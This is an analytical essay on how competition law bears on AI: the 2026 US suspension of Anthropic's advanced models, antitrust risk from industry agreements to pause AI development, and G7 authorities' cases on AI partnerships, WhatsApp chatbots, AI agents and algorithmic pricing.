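Security claims invite suspicion because a company that profits from keeping customers locked in can use them as an excuse. An authority can test such a claim by asking whether the company imposes the same restriction on its own products, and whether a narrower one would work. Critics make a similar charge about safety laws. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares strict rules on open models to an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs cannot enter the market. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of trying to lock in his company's dominance.

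Two days later, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

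LBC reported that experts had warned that models like Mythos could greatly speed up cyberattacks, particularly on banks and other industries with old, interconnected computer systems. Anthropic replied that rivals' models could also find minor bugs in code. If so, the order may have done more to move customers to other suppliers than to reduce the danger. The order also harmed security, because some of the frustrated customers worked in cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

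The restriction lasted less than three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. When the government lifted its order on 30 June, Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for selected US-based organisations with federal approval, according to Newsday.

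The government could withdraw the models only because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. If the weights had been open, an order to the company would not have affected existing copies. This is a good reason not to force developers to publish the weights of their most capable models. The episode also strengthens the case for interoperability, because customers lost a product overnight, and those who could easily move their data and software to another supplier would have suffered least.

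The authorities' promise to scrutinise companies' claims does not solve competition problems that governments create. After 30 June, an American security firm with federal approval could use Mythos 5, while a Canadian or German competitor could not. A G7 government had made that decision; no company had invented a security excuse to exclude them. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI that same month. Such a scheme might give firms in allied countries access, but it would also make a company's ability to compete depend on which governments trust it.

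### Whether competition makes AI safer

The G7 competition authorities hope that competition will make AI safer and prevent "races to the bottom", but many AI researchers believe that competition causes such races.

The authorities' view makes sense where customers can judge safety and suffer if it is poor. A hospital that compares AI assistants will avoid one that often invents drug doses, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem. With only one supplier, the hospital would have to accept the product or go without. Amodei has hoped for a wider "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

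Competition works less well when the harm falls on people who are not customers. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims had no say in which model the attacker used. A developer that spends six more months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay and receives little of the benefit. Suppose two developers each gain 10 if both wait and 6 if both release immediately. If only one waits, it gains 2 and its rival gains 12. Each does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both gain 6 instead of the 10 they would have gained if both had waited.

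Amanda Askell and colleagues described this collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The problem also helps explain why appeals to conscience have failed. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused.

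In July 2026, employees of several leading AI developers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that developers must coordinate to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

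### When an agreement to slow down could break the law

The communiqué does not address agreements between AI developers to slow down for safety. Competition law applies to these agreements, and in the United States it could treat such an agreement much like a cartel.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

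Much depends on the design. Felstead examined a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk varies between versions of the scheme:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
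- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- The developers sign an agreement with one another. The risk is highest here, and a court might condemn the agreement per se.

Developers will pause only if they can verify that their rivals have stopped and can penalise those that cheat. But the written commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective are also good evidence of an agreement, so they make the pause legally dangerous.

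Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient towards AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company could find out only by risking years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

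EU law also forbids competitors to agree to limit production or technical development. It allows an exception if the agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. It is unclear whether a lower risk of catastrophe would count as such a benefit.

Most cooperation on safety is far less risky than a pause. Companies could share information about a cyberattack, for example, without limiting what any of them sells. Yet uncertainty about the law can discourage this kind of cooperation too. Just Security reported that in-house lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a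 Lawfare analysis suggesting that competition law may have discouraged them from going further. That is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

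FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He reasoned that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let existing firms cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that he was giving a personal opinion, so his remarks were not an official legal analysis. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse".

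On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. To win, they will have to prove an agreement, and public support for an essay is weaker evidence of one than a shared timetable would be.

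The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collects anonymous responses from competition law experts. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another said agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack the expertise and might soon have to consider many other social goals.

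The FTC and the Justice Department had an opportunity to give such guidance in February 2026, when they asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, urged them to define safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would reassure a cautious lawyer but would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

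Legislation would offer more protection. Felstead pointed out that if a law required developers to stop work on a model that crossed a danger threshold, those that obeyed would not be conspiring. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. A company needs no exemption for steps it takes alone, but its rivals do not have to follow. A law could bind them all, though Ferguson's concern would remain if small developers could not afford to comply.

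## What the G7 authorities have done since October 2024

Since the Rome summit, the G7 authorities have studied AI markets at length but have made few binding decisions about them. They closed their reviews of the best-known AI partnerships without prohibiting any, and their strongest measures concern WhatsApp and software that recommends rents. Several of these matters began before October 2024, so the communiqué cannot have caused them.

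| Concern | Matter and authority | Began | Legal question | Outcome or major step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships | Microsoft and OpenAI (CMA) | December 2023 | Had Microsoft's influence grown into control? | No power to review, March 2025 |
| Hiring | Microsoft and Inflection (Bundeskartellamt) | 2024 | Was it a merger, and did Inflection do enough business in Germany? | A merger, but outside the authority's powers, November 2024 |
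| Control of chips | Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai (European Commission) | October 2024 | Would the deal significantly reduce competition? | Approved without conditions, December 2024 |
| Platform power | Meta's AI in WhatsApp (AGCM) | July 2025 | Did Meta abuse a dominant position? | Temporary order against Meta, December 2025 |
| Platform power | Rival chatbots on WhatsApp (European Commission) | December 2025 | Did Meta abuse a dominant position? | Commission proposed a temporary order, February 2026 |
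| Algorithmic pricing | RealPage (US Justice Department) | August 2024 | Did landlords share data in a way that restrained trade? | Proposed settlement, November 2025 |

### Partnerships and hiring

In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The report came out three months after the Rome summit, but the FTC had demanded the companies' documents in January 2024, and most of the staff's information dated from September 2024 or earlier.

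The staff found that the AI developers had given the cloud companies shares and also had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. For example, a cloud company might invest $5 billion and require the developer to spend $4 billion of it in the investor's data centres. The developer would get the computing power it needs, but most of the money would return to the investor as revenue, and a rival cloud company could not win that business even with a better offer. Some cloud companies also gained rights to be consulted and access to confidential information about models, chip designs and customers' spending.

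All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to its section on possible harm to competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He pointed out that the staff had said the partnerships' effect on competition was outside the report's scope. He also warned against hasty regulation of AI and against attempts by large technology companies to control AI developers that might threaten them. Ferguson became FTC chairman three days later, so his statement is a better guide to later American policy than the section he rejected.

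The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to look more closely at large technology companies' role in AI, since President Trump and the Republican commissioners had called for tougher enforcement against them. Seven months later, another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, still considered the report's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

In Britain, the CMA spent 15 months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, then decided it had no power to review it. It became interested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft appeared to help bring him back within days. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the authority can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, actual control of that policy, or full legal control. It can also review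 a deal that raises a company's control from one of these levels to a higher one. In either case, the target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must together supply more than 25% of some product or service in the UK.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but could not appoint a director to its board. It had more influence as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. In January 2025 the companies loosened that arrangement. OpenAI could build data centres with other partners, though Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over most new capacity. Largely because of this change, the CMA concluded in March that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

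Microsoft had held that influence since 2019, too long ago for the CMA to act. Under British law, the authority normally has four months after a completed deal becomes public to refer it for in-depth investigation. A large company can therefore gain influence over a small start-up before anyone pays attention, then deepen the relationship for years. The authority can then step in only if it can show that the relationship has reached a higher level of control. The CMA had not assessed whether the partnership was harmful, and it stressed that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless.

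TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected political pressure. The government wanted regulators to promote economic growth and had replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025. The CMA formally launched its inquiry on 4 March and closed it on 5 March, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). These dates are weak evidence of pressure, because the CMA had been gathering information since 2023 and the formal launch only started a statutory clock. The new computing contract also gave the CMA a legal reason for its decision, though outsiders cannot tell whether pressure affected a close judgement.

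The CMA opened reviews of four other AI deals, according to the law firm Weil: Microsoft's with Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Alphabet's with Anthropic. It found that it had the power to review only the Inflection deal. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid for a licence to its technology, without buying the company. The CMA decided that the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired. It still cleared the deal in September 2024, a month before the Rome summit, because Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor.

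The Bundeskartellamt agreed in November 2024 that hiring a team in this way could be a merger. But German law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, which Inflection did not have. The two decisions make it harder for a company to avoid merger control by hiring people instead of buying shares, at least in those two countries. They do not help when the start-up has few local customers, as young AI developers often do, even if its technology could become important everywhere.

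Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai shows how an authority can get a deal reviewed when the target's sales are too small for an automatic EU review. Run:ai makes software that divides AI work among many chips. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, used its call-in power and referred the deal to the European Commission, which examined whether Nvidia might make its chips work badly with competing software. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024, partly because customers had alternatives to Run:ai.

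### Platforms, cloud computing and AI agents

The authorities acted most quickly over WhatsApp. In July 2025 AGCM opened an investigation into Meta for adding its own AI assistant to the app without users asking for it. Meta then changed its terms for businesses to bar companies whose main product was an AI chatbot from offering it through WhatsApp. The change excluded general assistants that competed with Meta's, but an airline, for example, could still use a chatbot to answer passengers' questions.

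AGCM added the new terms to its investigation in November 2025 and in December ordered Meta to suspend them. The temporary order required initial evidence of an abuse, rather than proof, and a risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition before the investigation ended. The European Commission also opened a case in December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose a temporary order too. Meta responded in March by offering to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee. The dispute is now about the size of the fee, since one that small developers can't afford would exclude them just as a ban does.

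These cases fit the communiqué's call to act before harm becomes irreversible, but both authorities could have done the same without it. They relied on the EU's general ban on abuse of dominance and on powers to issue temporary orders, which are much older than the communiqué.

Action on cloud computing has been slower. In July 2025, after an investigation that began in October 2023, a CMA inquiry group concluded that competition in British cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the authority consider a further investigation under its newer digital markets powers, which could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

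*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. The authority opened the inquiry in January 2026. It built agents and gave them 550 shopping queries, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The opinion runs to more than 3,700 pages, including annexes.

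The French authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. The OECD's count of 47 language model developers makes the industry look much less concentrated, but both figures can be accurate because many companies can develop a model while most people use agents from only three. The boundaries of such a new market are uncertain, though, and its leaders could change quickly.

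The authority also called for vigilance over whether people can switch between AI services on their devices and over how agents select their answers, according to MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026). Someone who asks an agent for running shoes may see three pairs instead of a page of search results, and so has little chance of noticing if the agent's owner favours shops that pay it. The authority wanted European enforcers to monitor large technology companies' investments in newer AI firms. Its opinion is advisory and does not require companies to change their products.

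Japan's competition authority, the JFTC, has taken a similar approach. It published a discussion paper on generative AI on 2 October 2024, two days before the G7 adopted the communiqué, and a fuller report in June 2025. It looked at access to chips and data, self-preferencing, tying, and partnerships that bring in skilled staff. The report was a market study and accused no company of breaking the law. Such studies help an authority recognise a problem sooner, but until somebody acts on the findings, they do not help a developer that cannot get chips.

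### Algorithmic pricing

The leading case on algorithmic pricing also began before the Rome communiqué. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They claimed that landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, knowing that it would use their information and their competitors' to recommend rents to all of them. The plaintiffs brought this claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and also accused RealPage of unlawfully monopolising the market for such software.

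The department proposed a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to calculate current recommendations, and could train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. Landlords could still use the software with their own rent and vacancy data. RealPage accepted a court-appointed monitor but did not admit wrongdoing.

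The settlement gives other software companies an idea of what the department objects to, but no court decided whether landlords who separately accept recommendations from the same program have made an illegal agreement. The case also concerns shared confidential data, which is easier to prove than algorithmic collusion, where independent programs learn to keep prices high. The authorities' concern about such collusion therefore remains untested.

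### The summits in Ottawa and Paris

The G7 authorities and policymakers met in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025, with algorithmic pricing as the main subject. They discussed how to detect harmful practices and compared recent cases, using a note the OECD had written at Canada's request. The authorities also updated their compendium on digital markets. The Competition Bureau's release mentions no new communiqué.

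The release lists delegates from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not from the United States. The US federal government had shut down for lack of funding on 1 October, the day the summit opened. The shutdown most likely explains the Americans' absence, although neither the Canadian nor the French release gives a reason. There is no good evidence of a boycott. The French release, from the Autorité de la concurrence, still lists both the Justice Department and the FTC among the G7 competition authorities. In it, the Autorité's president, Benoît Cœuré, praised the members' "mutual trust" and promised another meeting in 2026.

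That meeting took place in Paris on 4 December 2026 and covered key inputs into AI, which had also been the main concern of the Rome communiqué. The Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) describes the participants as competition authorities and government representatives of the G7. It does not list the delegations or mention a joint text. After the Rome summit, the Autorité had named the United States among the participants and announced the communiqué straight away. These omissions are not enough to conclude that the Americans stayed away from Paris or that the group failed to agree.

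Three months before the Paris summit, France's Autorité de la concurrence warned in a speech in Xi'an, China, that trade tensions and industrial policy could create pressure to use competition rules for geopolitical ends (*2026 National Fair Competition Conference of China*, 2026). It considered those ends legitimate but wanted governments to pursue them with other tools. It named no country. The warning matters for AI because chips and models are now subjects of trade and security policy, so a company may see a competition case against it as an attack on its home country's industry, whatever the evidence.

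### The change in American policy

When the Justice Department and the FTC joined the communiqué, the Biden administration wanted competition authorities to take an active part in AI policy. Its 2023 executive order on AI had encouraged the FTC to use its powers to protect competition in the industry. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in place of Lina Khan. In March, Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. The new administration's main aim in AI policy was American leadership, and it saw much regulation as an obstacle.

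The AI Action Plan of July 2025 applied this policy to the FTC's earlier work. It called for a review of all investigations the commission had started under Biden, to ensure that they did not rely on legal theories that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of final orders and settlements, so that any with the same effect could be changed or cancelled. The plan did not distinguish between competition and consumer protection cases.

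In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson had opposed the case as a commissioner in September 2024. The review therefore had practical effects, but Rytr was a consumer protection case. It is weaker evidence about competition enforcement, where Ferguson had been much more willing to act against large companies.

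The Trump administration continued several competition cases. It took over the RealPage lawsuit and negotiated the settlement. It also continued the internet search case that the Justice Department had filed against Google in 2020, during Trump's first term. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused the department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he took into account that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Both sides appealed.

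The ban on exclusive Gemini contracts addresses the concern that incumbents will extend their power into AI. Without it, Google could have paid a phone maker to install Gemini and no other assistant, much as it had paid to make its search engine the default. The court based its ruling on the Sherman Act, not on the communiqué.

One reading of this record is that the common position has weakened. The United States has moved away from the communiqué's openness to new regulation and has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies. A European authority that takes on Meta or Google can no longer count on political support from the US government, even if American officials are pursuing a similar case at home. No American delegates were listed at the Ottawa summit, which produced a compendium of separate national approaches instead of a new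 joint position.

Another view is that little has changed in practice, because the authorities have always enforced their own laws. The US Justice Department has obtained restrictions on Google and negotiated restrictions on RealPage, Italy's AGCM has acted against Meta, and the French authority continues to monitor partnerships.

The second view is more convincing on enforcement against conduct that existing law covers, such as exclusive contracts or the exchange of confidential prices, and the first on regulation and the idea that governments should shape AI markets before anyone has broken the law. Each view is partly convincing on partnerships. American, British and French officials have all treated them as a possible threat to competition, but the British and German reviews mostly ended because merger law did not cover the deals, and the FTC's study did not try to measure any harm.
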